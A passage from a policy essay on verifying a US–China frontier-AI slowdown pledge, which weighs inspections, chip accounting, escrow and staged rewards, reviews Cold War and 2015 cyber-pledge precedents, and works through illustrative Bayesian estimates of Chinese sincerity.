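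A cheater would also try to hide its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be hard to hide. Electricity records might help inspectors find one, since 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. But Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that some naval reactors can generate that much, so a state might be able to power a large project without the public grid.

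The limit in the pledge determines how many chips a cheater would need. An H100 can carry out roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would need about eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but only three days to exceed the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. Even 1,000 chips could exceed the lower limit in a month, and a cheater could do this in a building that looked like a hotel. Inspectors could therefore enforce the higher limit much more easily, but it might require nothing new of Beijing.

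This problem would get worse. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. The two countries would have to keep lowering the limit to keep the same models out of reach, and a cheater could then break it with a smaller facility.

A secret project's staff might be easier to find than its buildings. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Any of these workers might report a secret project, contradict a colleague in an interview or attract the attention of a foreign intelligence agency. Several weak detection methods could also be effective together. Three independent methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of exposing a project, would together have a 66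 per cent chance, enough to deter the cheater in the example.

But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods are, and they expect secret projects to need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. A detection rate above 58 per cent seems achievable for a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of staff, but much less likely for a small team working on better training methods.

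### What the inspectors would learn

The main objection to inspection is that a sincere government might refuse it to protect its secrets. Vaynman and Andrew Coe made the general argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). For an arms agreement to work, each country must reveal enough to show that it is complying, but not so much that its rival could exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman found that governments often could not do both, for example during the Cold War.

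A Chinese laboratory's files might contain military contracts and details of weaknesses in its computer security as well as its training methods. If exposing all this lowered a government's payoff by 3, the sincere government would lose 1 by matching, so it would refuse. The temporary complier would still gain 3. The cheater would gain 0.4 on average if its chance of getting caught were only 30 per cent. Inspection would then deter only the sincere government, the one Washington wanted as a partner.

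AI Frontiers replies that such secrets already leak. AI researchers change employers, publish their work and post breakthroughs on company chat systems. A foreign state can also bribe or coerce employees, or break into the company's computers. AI Frontiers argues that if a country tried to race ahead in secret, its rival would soon steal enough to catch up.

This answer is reasonable for training methods, especially those of American companies, but weaker for Chinese military work, which Beijing guards more closely than a company guards its chat system. Occasional theft also reveals less than permanent access. A spy may get part of a design and not know whether it is current, while an inspector can read the whole file and ask its author to explain it. The existing leaks therefore reduce the harm from exposure but don't eliminate it.

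Inspection would also benefit the country that was behind, because Chinese inspectors would read the best American research and keep what they learned if the agreement collapsed. Suppose this knowledge were worth 2 to any Chinese government, including one that later got caught. The sincere government could then tolerate up to 4 of exposure, but the cheater's average payoff would become 9 − 12q, so inspectors would need a 75 per cent chance of catching it. American companies might also be even less willing than Chinese ones to let the inspectors in.

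Baker and colleagues describe a more discreet method. The United States would supply and guard a set of computers for checking Chinese companies' work, and China would control everything that left the building. A company would load its models, data and code, and the computers would run tests that both governments had agreed on. Only a short answer such as "pass" would come out. The same arrangement would apply in reverse to American companies.

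That would protect a sincere government's secrets without hiding a cheater's violations. But engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology, and until they do, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around most technical checks. AI Frontiers proposes using human inspectors now and developing better tools during the slowdown. Beijing would therefore have to accept the most intrusive form of inspection first, when it had the least reason to trust the inspectors.

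### Assets in escrow

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by putting valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. China could do the same to reassure the United States. If the cheater in the example put up assets worth 12, its average payoff would fall to 7 − 24q, and inspectors would need only a 29 per cent chance of catching it.

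A deposit can therefore make up for weak inspection, but only to a point. If inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of catching the cheater, the deposit would have to be worth 58, about seven times the value of American restraint. With a 5 per cent chance of being falsely accused, a sincere government would lose 0.6 on average from a deposit of 12 but 2.9 from a deposit of 58, so it would refuse the larger one.

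A temporary complier would try to get its deposit back before it left. Patell and Guest offer two solutions to this problem. The third party could keep the assets until well after the country had reached an agreed level of AI. Or the country could deposit something it could keep using indefinitely, such as AI chips. For example, China might keep many of its chips in Switzerland and use them over the internet, on the understanding that the Swiss would seize them if China broke the pledge or abandoned it.

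A temporary complier that planned to leave would then expect to lose the chips. If they were worth more than 6 to it, matching and leaving would be worse than refusing. But it might instead match and stay, if it would rather give up its chance to lead than lose the chips. In that case, the United States would get lasting restraint from China without finding out that the Chinese government was insincere.

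Washington would also have to make an exception to its November limits on the chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

A deposit could also lose its deterrent value. Patell and Guest warn that a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. They suggest increasing the deposit over time, or using things that AI couldn't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. They also worry that a country with overwhelming military power might take its assets back. That would be less of a concern if China had only just caught up with the United States.

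### Laws, audits and whistleblowers

Beijing could write the limit into Chinese law, require companies to register large training runs, and publish the penalties for breaking the rules. A sincere government would lose little by doing this, since it would need such a law to control its own companies. But a cheater would also lose little, because publishing rules is part of appearing to comply, and it could still exempt the army or tell the auditors which buildings to avoid.

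The United States has a similar problem. Patell and Guest note that the secretary of defense can waive the normal reporting rules for some secret programmes, so that only a few members of Congress and their staff learn about them. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether an American AI law would cover those programmes.

Domestic rules would better counter the excuse that a company had disobeyed. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government should be expected to notice violations on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, and to report them. Suppose Chinese law required every large data centre to register its training runs with a ministry. Incompetence might explain one forbidden run that inspectors found and the ministry hadn't reported, but if they found three, Beijing would struggle to convince anyone that it hadn't known.

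A law that protected whistleblowers would be harder for a cheater to accept. Baker and colleagues would let employees see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and perhaps collect rewards for reporting violations. China broadened its counter-espionage law in 2023, and an engineer who discussed his work with American inspectors would presumably risk prosecution under it. If Beijing exempted such conversations and then cheated, anyone who worked on its secret project could expose it. But a sincere government might also refuse because it distrusts unsupervised contact with foreigners, so refusal would not show an intent to cheat.

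### Releasing the reward in stages

The formula 7 − 12q assumes that the United States can take its whole reward back from a cheater. The United States can resume racing, but it can't recover the months in which its companies held back.

Suppose there are four inspections, each with a 20 per cent chance of exposing the cheater, for a total chance of about 59 per cent. If the United States delivered all its restraint before the first inspection, the cheater would keep the 8 even if caught, and would gain 4.6 on average. If the United States delivered a quarter of its restraint after each clean inspection, the cheater would gain 1.4 on average. If it withheld all its restraint until after the last inspection, the cheater would lose about 0.1 on average, and so would refuse.

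The last arrangement deters the cheater best, but it is also the hardest for a sincere government to accept, because that government would have to hold back its companies first and trust Washington to deliver the reward later. It would give up 4 for a reward of 6, so it would refuse if it saw less than a two-in-three chance that Washington would deliver. After a year of hearing Bessent say that America must stay ahead, it might well put the chance lower than that. Releasing the reward gradually is a compromise between deterring the cheater and keeping the sincere government willing to take part.

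The United States could also offer rewards other than its own restraint, but some would be unwise. If it sold China advanced chips after each successful inspection, a China that planned to comply only for a while would use them to catch up, and Washington couldn't easily get them back. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as an incentive to join their agreement. If the chips stayed in monitored data centres, the United States could withdraw access from a country that broke the rules.

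If China complied only while it was behind, it would still receive every instalment due in that period. Staging the reward would matter only if much of it came after China had caught up.

### Renewal once the two sides are level

A temporary complier gives up only 2 by keeping the pledge while it is behind. Once it has caught up, it would also give up a real chance to lead. Suppose it would then give up 9 in total by complying, the same as the cheater would. If the pledge came up for renewal at that point, the temporary complier would lose a net 1 by renewing, while the sincere government would still gain 2. The temporary complier would therefore leave, provided that inspections were strong enough to stop it from renewing and then cheating.

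Washington would learn whether China was sincere only after losing its lead. A renewal date would also let a government that meant to comply only for a while leave without breaking its word. The two countries could instead make the pledge permanent and keep China's deposit in escrow for some years after China caught up. That would make leaving harder, but it might also persuade an insincere government to keep complying.

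The test works only if China catches up. Under a freeze or an equal slowdown, the gap might never close, and the temporary complier would never have to choose. Negotiators would also have to agree on what "level" meant, which is hard because the size of the gap depends on the skill tested. A fixed date would avoid that disagreement, but if it came too soon, a temporary complier could still be willing to renew.

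Washington might be able to test China's sincerity before China caught up in everything. By October 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese, so China already had a lead to lose in one part of the industry. The two governments could agree that none of their companies would publish open-weight models with dangerous cyber skills. A government that kept pledges only because it was behind would have less reason to keep this one. Breaches would also be easy to find, since anyone can download an open-weight model and test it.

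A sincere government might refuse this limit because its companies rely on open models to win customers, so a refusal would be hard to interpret. But if Beijing accepted the limit and kept to it for a year, that would be better evidence of sincerity than accepting a training limit that no Chinese company was about to reach.

### Small steps without conditions

The United States could also begin without a bargain. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a Cold War strategy called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). One country announces a small concession, carries it out whatever its rival does, and invites the rival to respond in its own way. It keeps making small concessions for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, and makes larger ones if the rival reciprocates. Each concession must be visible to the rival and small enough that the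 country stays safe even if the rival exploits it.

For example, Washington could open one American data centre to Chinese observers for a month and invite Beijing to do something similar. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, but as the first stage of a much stricter agreement.

Under Osgood's plan, Beijing would already have received the first American concession, but it could still be responding to get the next one. Both a cheater and a temporary complier would gladly exchange small concessions for larger ones. A Chinese response would therefore be weaker evidence of sincerity than a match that came with inspectors and a deposit. Silence wouldn't prove much either, because Beijing might think the concession was a trick or too small to deserve an answer.

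As in the assurance game, even a sincere Chinese government will race if it doubts that the United States will hold back. A few unconditional American concessions might reduce that doubt. If Washington then made a conditional offer with inspections, a sincere Beijing would be more likely to accept it, so a refusal would be a more reliable sign of insincerity.

### How the terms compare

The figures below come from the invented example and its assumptions about penalties, so they illustrate how each term works and do not estimate its real effect.

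| Term | Sincere government | Cheater | Temporary complier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors inside laboratories** | Refuses if exposing its secrets costs more than 2 | Refuses if its chance of getting caught is above 58% | Passes every inspection |
| **Chip accounting** | Must reveal where its chips are and show that their use adds up | Must hide chips, electricity and staff, which is easier if the limit is low | Passes, and can go on building up declared chips |
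| **Assets worth 12 in escrow** | Gets them back, but risks losing them through a false accusation | Refuses if its chance of getting caught is above 29% | Waits for their return, unless it forfeits them by leaving |
| **Domestic rules and audits** | Gives up little, since it needs the rules anyway | Gives up little, unless employees can safely report it | Gives up little |
| **Rewards in stages** | Must restrain itself first and trust Washington to deliver | Gains less before it gets caught | Collects every reward due before it catches up |
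| **Renewal once level** | Gains 2 by renewing | Renews if it can still cheat undetected | Loses 1 by renewing, so it leaves |
| **Small unconditional steps** | Gives up little and has more reason to trust Washington | Gives up little by responding | Gives up little by responding |

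## What matched pledges revealed in earlier rivalries

Rival governments have matched each other's pledges before, although neither Washington nor Beijing has yet done so on frontier AI. In some cases, later evidence showed what a government was really doing when it agreed. Four of the five cases here come from the Cold War, and the fifth involves Xi.

### Austria, 1955

After the Second World War, American, British, French and Soviet troops occupied Austria, and for years their governments could not agree on a treaty that would let the troops leave. Six weeks after Stalin died, President Eisenhower (1953), in *The Chance for Peace*, made that treaty a test of the new Soviet leaders. He said he cared nothing for "mere rhetoric", but that a Soviet signature would be one of several "impressive signs of sincere intent".

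The Soviet Union met the test two years later. In February 1955 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, stopped insisting that the troops stay until there was a peace treaty with Germany. In April an Austrian delegation went to Moscow and settled the terms in four days. Ferring's *The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 and the Cold War* reports that Moscow would return the oil fields and businesses it had seized, in exchange for $152 million in goods and payments and ten million tons of crude oil. Austria would become neutral on the Swiss model, and every occupying soldier would leave by the end of the year. The four powers signed on 15 May. Verifying the Soviet withdrawal required no inspectors, because the Austrians could see whether the garrisons had gone.

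Eisenhower did not conclude that the Soviet leaders were sincere. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 245th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records his belief that the Soviet move had Germany "in mind as the real target". West Germany was about to join NATO, and the Austrian example might tempt Germans to choose neutrality instead. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, credited Western toughness. *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955* (Bischof, 1992) calls the treaty the first substantial Soviet concession to the West in Europe since the war. Yet by the autumn, according to Time's *The Acid Test*, Eisenhower had set another test, a foreign ministers' conference in Geneva where Dulles hoped to obtain German reunification.

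Eisenhower's apparent change of standard may partly reflect people's tendency to discount a rival's concessions. Larson's *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (1987) observes that when people saw the Cold War as a struggle between incompatible ways of life, they found it unthinkable that the superpowers had interests in common. But Eisenhower also had a good reason for his doubts. When he set the test in 1953, West Germany had no army. By 1955 the Western powers had agreed to arm it, which gave Moscow a new reason to sign, to keep them from arming Austria too. This made the Soviet signature weaker evidence of sincerity.

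Moscow also gave up little by signing. Ferring points out that Soviet oil production had almost tripled since 1947, so Moscow hardly needed Austrian oil, and that it was apparently losing money on its other businesses there. Western troops had to leave too, which cut NATO's route between West Germany and Italy. Ferring thinks Moscow mainly wanted to impress neutral countries in Asia and Africa, and that Germany was a side issue. On either account, a Soviet government that still meant to win the Cold War would have signed.

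The treaty carried one risk for Moscow. Moscow's official reason for keeping troops in Hungary and Romania was to protect supply lines to Austria, and Hungarians began to hope that those troops would leave too. But the day before the treaty, the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Warsaw Pact, which gave the troops a new legal basis, according to Blinken OSA Archivum.

American motives were no purer. Official policy was to "vigorously resist" a neutral Austria, but the National Security Council let Dulles depart from it because the United States could not risk being alone in blocking the treaty. A Soviet analyst would have been wrong to take the American signature as a sign of goodwill.

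Both sides kept the treaty. Mueller's *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?* draws on Russian archives to show that the Kremlin presented its relations with Austria as an example of what other Western countries could gain by declaring neutrality. That fits Eisenhower's suspicion fairly well. The match was a good guide to how Moscow would treat Austria but a bad one to how it would treat neighboring Hungary, where Soviet troops crushed an uprising in November 1956.

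### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The superpowers made two conditional pledges about nuclear testing within five years. They and Britain carried out 231 tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union suspended its own. The Soviet Union stopped too after a few last tests that autumn, and the moratorium lasted almost three years.

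No inspectors checked compliance with the nuclear testing moratorium. The American and British governments wanted an international inspection system, mainly because underground explosions were hard to detect, but could not agree on one with Moscow. American officials therefore worried that the Soviet Union was testing in secret. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Moscow announced on 30 August 1961 that it was testing again. It had carried out three tests by 5 September, when President Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume.

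A country can hardly prepare three nuclear tests in a week, so the Soviet Union must have been getting ready while it was still keeping the moratorium. The Americans had been looking for cheating, but the Soviet government behaved more like one that complies only for a time. Soviet leaders may have planned to leave from the start, or they may have changed their minds, since France had begun testing in 1960 and the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin by 1961. Nearly three years of apparent compliance had given Washington no warning that Soviet tests would resume.

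Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, saying in a speech in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and within two months the two governments and Britain had completed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. Each could check the others' compliance from its own territory, because a test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris across borders.

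The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called what followed "the Kennedy experiment". Both sides announced cuts in military spending and in production of nuclear material for weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. Russia Matters reports that they did not negotiate these steps in detail. The approach resembled Osgood's GRIT. The Belfer Center points out that the United States could have reversed its concessions without major harm to its security if Moscow had not responded.

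The Soviet Union could have reversed its own steps just as easily, so they revealed little about what it would do when more was at stake. The experiment stalled that autumn, before either side had risked much. Etzioni attributed this to excessive public hopes, objections from allies such as West Germany, and an approaching American election, none of which concerned Soviet sincerity.

The test ban lasted, but it did not slow the arms race. A critic in The New York Review of Books later complained that testing intensified after 1963 and helped engineers perfect missile defences and missiles with several warheads. Both superpowers had just finished large series of atmospheric tests when Kennedy spoke, and both could continue testing underground.

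The Soviet match involved some sacrifice. Moscow had earlier resisted exempting underground tests, partly because it thought the Americans and the British would be better at them, according to Goodby, writing for the Hoover Institution. When it agreed to the exemption in 1963, it accepted what it had regarded as a disadvantage. This is some evidence that Soviet leaders wanted the ban for its own sake, perhaps because their own people were breathing the fallout too, but not that they wanted to stop competing.

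### Biological weapons, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, so the Soviet Union did not have to sign to obtain American restraint, but it did sign in April 1972.

The R Street Institute says that the Soviet Union began secretly developing biological weapons on a massive scale immediately afterwards, and that the countries keeping the treaty "never saw the defection coming". Western governments grew suspicious in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the weapons programme had continued. South Africa and Iraq also turned out to have had secret programmes.

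This is the closest historical case to the cheater in the invented example. The Soviet government gained respectability by signing and only had to keep its weapons program secret, which it largely did for two decades. An observer in 1972 should have learned almost nothing from the signature, because a government that intended to build the weapons had every reason to sign.

The R Street Institute argues that the case shows the danger of formal limits where compliance is hard to verify. The warning is sound, but the treaty did less harm than it suggests. The United States had given up its weapons for its own reasons three years earlier and would probably have stayed without them even with no treaty. The Soviet signature added false confidence. Under an AI pledge, by contrast, American restraint would depend on China matching the pledge, so a hidden breach would harm the United States much more.

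The Soviet Union signed its first agreement limiting strategic missiles only a month after the convention. American satellites could count missile launchers, and the same Soviet leaders who broke the convention broadly kept to the missile limits. Asking whether a government is "a cheater" can therefore be misleading unless the question is about a particular pledge.

### Missiles in Europe, 1987

In 1981 President Reagan offered not to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Soviet leaders refused, and the American missiles began to arrive two years later. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and eventually accepted a version of the offer that covered more types of missile.

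Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. According to Brookings (2016), it eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, a total of 2,692 over three years. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. The Carnegie Endowment explains that it was also the first treaty to let American and Soviet inspectors work on each other's soil, including inside sensitive missile facilities.

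Kydd interprets Gorbachev's policies as the kind of reassurance his model describes, in which trustworthy governments accept risks that untrustworthy ones would not. The INF Treaty fits that interpretation well. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American officers into places that earlier Soviet leaders had kept secret. A Soviet government that hoped to intimidate Western Europe would have lost some of its best means of doing so. But the treaty didn't affect either side's long-range missiles, so Gorbachev could take this risk without leaving his country defenceless. The stake was therefore moderate, as it should be in the first round of Kydd's model.

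But the unequal numbers make the Soviet sacrifice look larger than it was. The Soviet Union had more of these missiles to begin with. American missiles in West Germany could also hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet ones could not reach most of the United States. A hard-headed Soviet general might have thought this a good trade. The inspections are better evidence of Gorbachev's intentions than the numbers, because a government planning to keep a secret force would have found them much harder to accept.

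Some historians argue that Gorbachev accepted the inspections because he had already come to trust Reagan. If so, his acceptance reflected his view of the Americans as well as his own intentions. An equally sincere Soviet leader who distrusted Reagan might have refused, and American observers would have taken him for a cheater.

Western officials also had more than the treaty by which to judge Gorbachev. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on superpower relations from 1985 to 1990, considers the treaty alongside his earlier unilateral arms control initiatives, the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and large cuts to conventional forces in Europe. The chapter examines whether these steps made each side confident of the other's intentions or left it uncertain. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, who edited a history of the treaty, call the agreement a decisive step towards ending the Cold War. Since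 the other concessions followed so closely, nobody can say how much Western opinion would have changed if Gorbachev had made concessions only on missiles.

Gorbachev's match may have revealed something about him, but it could not show what Vladimir Putin would do. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. A Chinese match would likewise be evidence about Xi, who is 73, but much weaker evidence about his successor.

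### Commercial hacking, 2015

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of ..." for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. It created no inspectors, so to check China's compliance, American officials had to rely on their own intelligence agencies and on security companies that investigate break-ins.

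Nine months later, one of those companies, FireEye, published *Redline Drawn* (2016), which examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye had found 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that the number under way had fallen from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that Beijing "appears to be abiding" by the pledge, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But a senior American official told Reuters that the U.S. government was still assessing whether China was fully complying (NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*).

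The official was right to be careful, because intrusions had begun to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye suggested several causes. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking companies. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. In the weeks before his visit to Washington, newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. Intrusions fell further as the visit approached, but FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that to avoid embarrassment. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) took the report to mean that the pledge itself had made little difference.

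Even the size of the fall is uncertain, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it had discovered. The blog emptywheel (2016) pointed out that the recent figures might rise as more victims asked the company to investigate old break-ins. Such delays can be long. One group entered an American software company's network in December 2012, took an interest in its navigation projects in 2014, and looked at them again in early 2016.

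The wording of the pledge created further doubt. It banned theft only for business purposes, but navigation software, for example, is useful to an army as well as to a business. FireEye said it could not always tell which purpose a theft served without seeing what the thief did with the data. It also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups, which included contractors, criminals and patriotic amateurs. Thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan after the pledge, and Beijing could have said that it did not "knowingly support" any of them.

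By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its word. That December the Justice Department charged two men, who it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, with a long campaign of hacking technology companies. China rejected the accusation. If the Americans were right, the events fit three kinds of government, all of which would have agreed to the pledge in 2015: one that complied while it feared sanctions and went back to stealing once the danger had passed, one that never stopped but got better at hiding it, and one that gave up on the pledge when Donald Trump started a trade war.

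### What made some matches informative

| Pledge | What keeping it required | How a breach would come to light | Would a government still seeking an advantage have matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Austria, 1955** | Leaving territory of little material value | Austrians would see the troops | Yes, to keep Austria out of NATO |
| **Test moratorium, 1958** | Stopping all nuclear tests | Easily in the air, with difficulty underground | Yes, until it needed to test again |
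| **Atmospheric tests, 1963** | Moving tests underground | Fallout would cross borders | Yes, since the arms race could continue |
| **Biological weapons, 1972** | Having no weapons programme | Through an accident or a defector | Yes, and the Soviet Union did |
| **INF missiles, 1987** | Destroying missiles and admitting inspectors | Inspectors would find missiles or gaps in the records | Possibly, but with much more to lose |
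| **Commercial hacking, 2015** | Ending some kinds of theft | Victims and security companies would find intruders | Yes, to avoid sanctions |

The INF Treaty was the most informative of these matches because complying meant a real loss for the Soviet Union and cheating was likely to be detected. Everyone could also see that the Soviet Union had left Austria and stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but this proved only that it had kept its word, since it could do both and remain as determined a rival as before.

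The hacking case shows that observers also need to know what a government was doing before it matched a pledge. FireEye could date the decline only because it had records going back to early 2013. For an AI pledge, Washington would want similar records of how fast Chinese companies were building data centres and enlarging their training runs.

Whether a leader takes a political risk may matter too. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, studied nine attempts by Soviet leaders to reassure the United States. He argues that American officials believed the ones in which the leaders put their own position at risk, for example by acting against the interests of the armed forces. If he is right, Americans would find a Chinese match more convincing if Xi imposed the limit on the army as well as on private companies.

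Bowen's theory explains when officials believe a signal, but they can believe a false one or reject a true one. He judges that the Americans assessed five of the nine signals correctly. He counts the Austrian treaty among the four they got wrong, though other historians may judge Eisenhower's suspicions less harshly. By his count, officials with spies, diplomats and years of experience of their rival did little better than chance.

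### How far to trust five cases

Five cases are far too few to show how often a match is sincere. They are also famous, and treaties usually become famous because they ended a frightening situation or concealed a scandal. The sample leaves out dull agreements that both sides kept for decades and offers that a sincere government refused. Even if half of these matches had been deceptive, it would not follow that a Chinese match had a one in two chance of being deceptive.

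Historians also reconstruct motives after they know how events turned out. Gorbachev's match looks sincere partly because the Cold War ended peacefully. But the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, only months after the last of the missiles were destroyed, so nobody saw what its government would have done if it had recovered its strength, which is the most important question about a temporary complier. Ferring, writing in the 1960s, had to infer Soviet motives in Austria largely from newspapers and published documents. Historians of the 2015 pledge are in a worse position, because Beijing has not opened its files.

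Of the five pledges, only the hacking pledge involved China. Unlike an AI pledge, it required almost nothing new of Washington, because the United States said it did not steal trade secrets for its companies. China agreed, under threat of sanctions, to stop something it denied doing. Its behaviour afterwards is some evidence of how Beijing responds to pressure, but it can't show how Beijing would respond if the United States gave up something valuable at the same time.

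## How far to update when Beijing matches

Earlier pledges don't give Washington a success rate it could apply to China. An American official can still work out how far a match should change her mind if she first estimates how likely each type of Chinese government would be to match. She can then use Bayes' rule, as the first baker did when she multiplied even odds by a likelihood ratio of 3 to get three to one.

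With three types of government instead of two, the update is easier to work out by counting. Suppose there are 1,000 possible Chinese governments, of which the official thinks 300 would be sincere, 400 cheaters and 300 temporary compliers. She makes her offer, crosses out the governments that would refuse it, and counts how many of each type are left. Her numbers and the other probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

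### Three matches

Suppose she offers a pledge that is easy to match, such as a limit on training runs that no Chinese company was about to reach. Nearly every government would accept, say 95 per cent of the sincere ones, 90 per cent of the cheaters and 95 per cent of the temporary compliers. Of the 930 governments that accept, 285 are sincere, or 31 per cent. She started at 30 per cent, so she has learned almost nothing from the acceptance.

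Suppose instead that she had offered a pledge that put inspectors inside the laboratories. Perhaps 60 per cent of sincere governments would accept, while the rest would refuse to protect their secrets. Only 10 per cent of cheaters would risk it, but 50 per cent of temporary compliers would. This leaves 180 sincere governments, 40 cheaters and 150 temporary compliers. The sincere share rises from 30 per cent to 49, and the cheaters' share falls from 40 per cent to 11. The temporary compliers' share also rises, from 30 per cent to 41, because so many cheaters have dropped out. The official should therefore raise her estimates of both the chance that Beijing is sincere and the chance that it is complying only until it catches up.

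Some years later China has caught up, and the inspected pledge comes up for renewal. Of the governments that accepted it, 80 per cent of the sincere ones renew, compared with 20 per cent of the temporary compliers and 10 per cent of the cheaters. That leaves 144 sincere governments, 30 temporary compliers and 4 cheaters, so the sincere share is 81 per cent. Renewal is informative because China would have more freedom to leave. Yoder observes that a state probably reveals its preferences at the peak of its power, when other countries constrain it least.

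| | Sincere | Cheater | Temporary complier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any offer** | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| **After a cheap match** | 31% | 39% | 31% |
| **After an inspected match** | 49% | 11% | 41% |
| **After an inspected match and a renewal** | 81% | 2% | 17% |

(Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The difference arises because a sincere government is only 1.03 times as likely as an insincere one to accept the pledge without inspections, but 2.2 times as likely to accept the inspected pledge. Among governments that accept the inspected pledge, a sincere one is 4.5 times as likely to renew it.

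### Which assumptions drive the result

The official needs to know how much more likely some types of government are to accept than others, but she doesn't have to predict whether Beijing will accept. If only 6 per cent of sincere governments, 1 per cent of cheaters and 5 per cent of temporary compliers would admit inspectors, a match would still take her to 49 per cent, because the ratios between those figures are unchanged.

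The table below changes one assumption at a time, except where noted, and shows the resulting probability that Beijing is sincere.

| Assumption | After an inspected match | After renewal |
|---|---|---|
| **As above** | 49% | 81% |
| **She starts at 10% sincere, 50% cheater, 40% temporary complier** | 19% | 52% |
| **She starts at 30% sincere and 70% cheater** | 72% | 95% |
| **She starts at 30% sincere and 70% temporary complier** | 34% | 67% |
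| **Only 30% of sincere governments admit inspectors** | 32% | 68% |
| **70% of temporary compliers admit inspectors** | 42% | 76% |
| **50% of cheaters admit inspectors, and 70% of those renew** | 34% | 46% |
| **50% of temporary compliers renew** | 49% | 65% |

How much an official should be reassured when Beijing admits inspectors depends on the kind of insincere government the official fears. Inspection is a good test of whether a government is cheating now, but it reveals little about whether that government will later abandon the pledge. Suppose two officials both start with a 30 per cent estimate that Beijing is sincere and differ only in what they fear. After Beijing admits inspectors, the one worried about cheating could raise that estimate to 72 per cent, while the one worried about withdrawal could raise it only to 34 per cent.

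The estimate for the sincere government matters just as much and is easy to overlook. If sincere governments are so protective of their secrets that only 30 per cent would let inspectors in, a match raises the official's estimate that Beijing is sincere from 30 per cent to 32. She would learn about as much from this demanding test as from the easily matched pledge.

The 50 per cent figure for temporary compliers is probably too low. In the earlier invented example, a temporary complier gained more than a sincere government by matching and could tolerate more exposure, so it would be more willing to match. The row with 70 per cent may therefore be closer to the truth, and at that figure the official's confidence that Beijing is sincere rises only to 42 per cent.

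Weak inspection ultimately does the most to undermine matching as evidence of sincerity. If half of all cheaters thought they could fool the inspectors, and most of those renewed the pledge, the sincere share would stay below 50 per cent even after China had caught up and renewed.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Beijing accepts ten pledges in a row that are easy to keep. If the official treated each as fresh evidence and applied the same percentages ten times, she would put the probability that Beijing is sincere at 36 per cent. No number of such pledges could take her past 50 per cent, because a temporary complier accepts them exactly as often as a sincere government does.

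Even 36 per cent is too high, and she should stay at about 31 per cent. A cheater that accepted the first pledge because it gave up nothing by doing so will accept the next nine for the same reason, so she learns almost nothing from the later acceptances. The many Chinese statements in favour of AI cooperation are largely evidence of this kind, so one more adds little.

The renewal calculation could contain a similar mistake, because the percentages at each stage have to describe the governments that got through the stage before. The 40 cheaters that admitted inspectors would presumably be the ones with the best hiding places, and a cheater that has fooled inspectors for years has good reason to renew. If 70 per cent of them renewed instead of 10, the sincere share after renewal would be 71 per cent, not 81.

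### Agreeing and complying

When Beijing accepts a pledge, it matches in words. The official should update separately on whether its companies then observe the limit.

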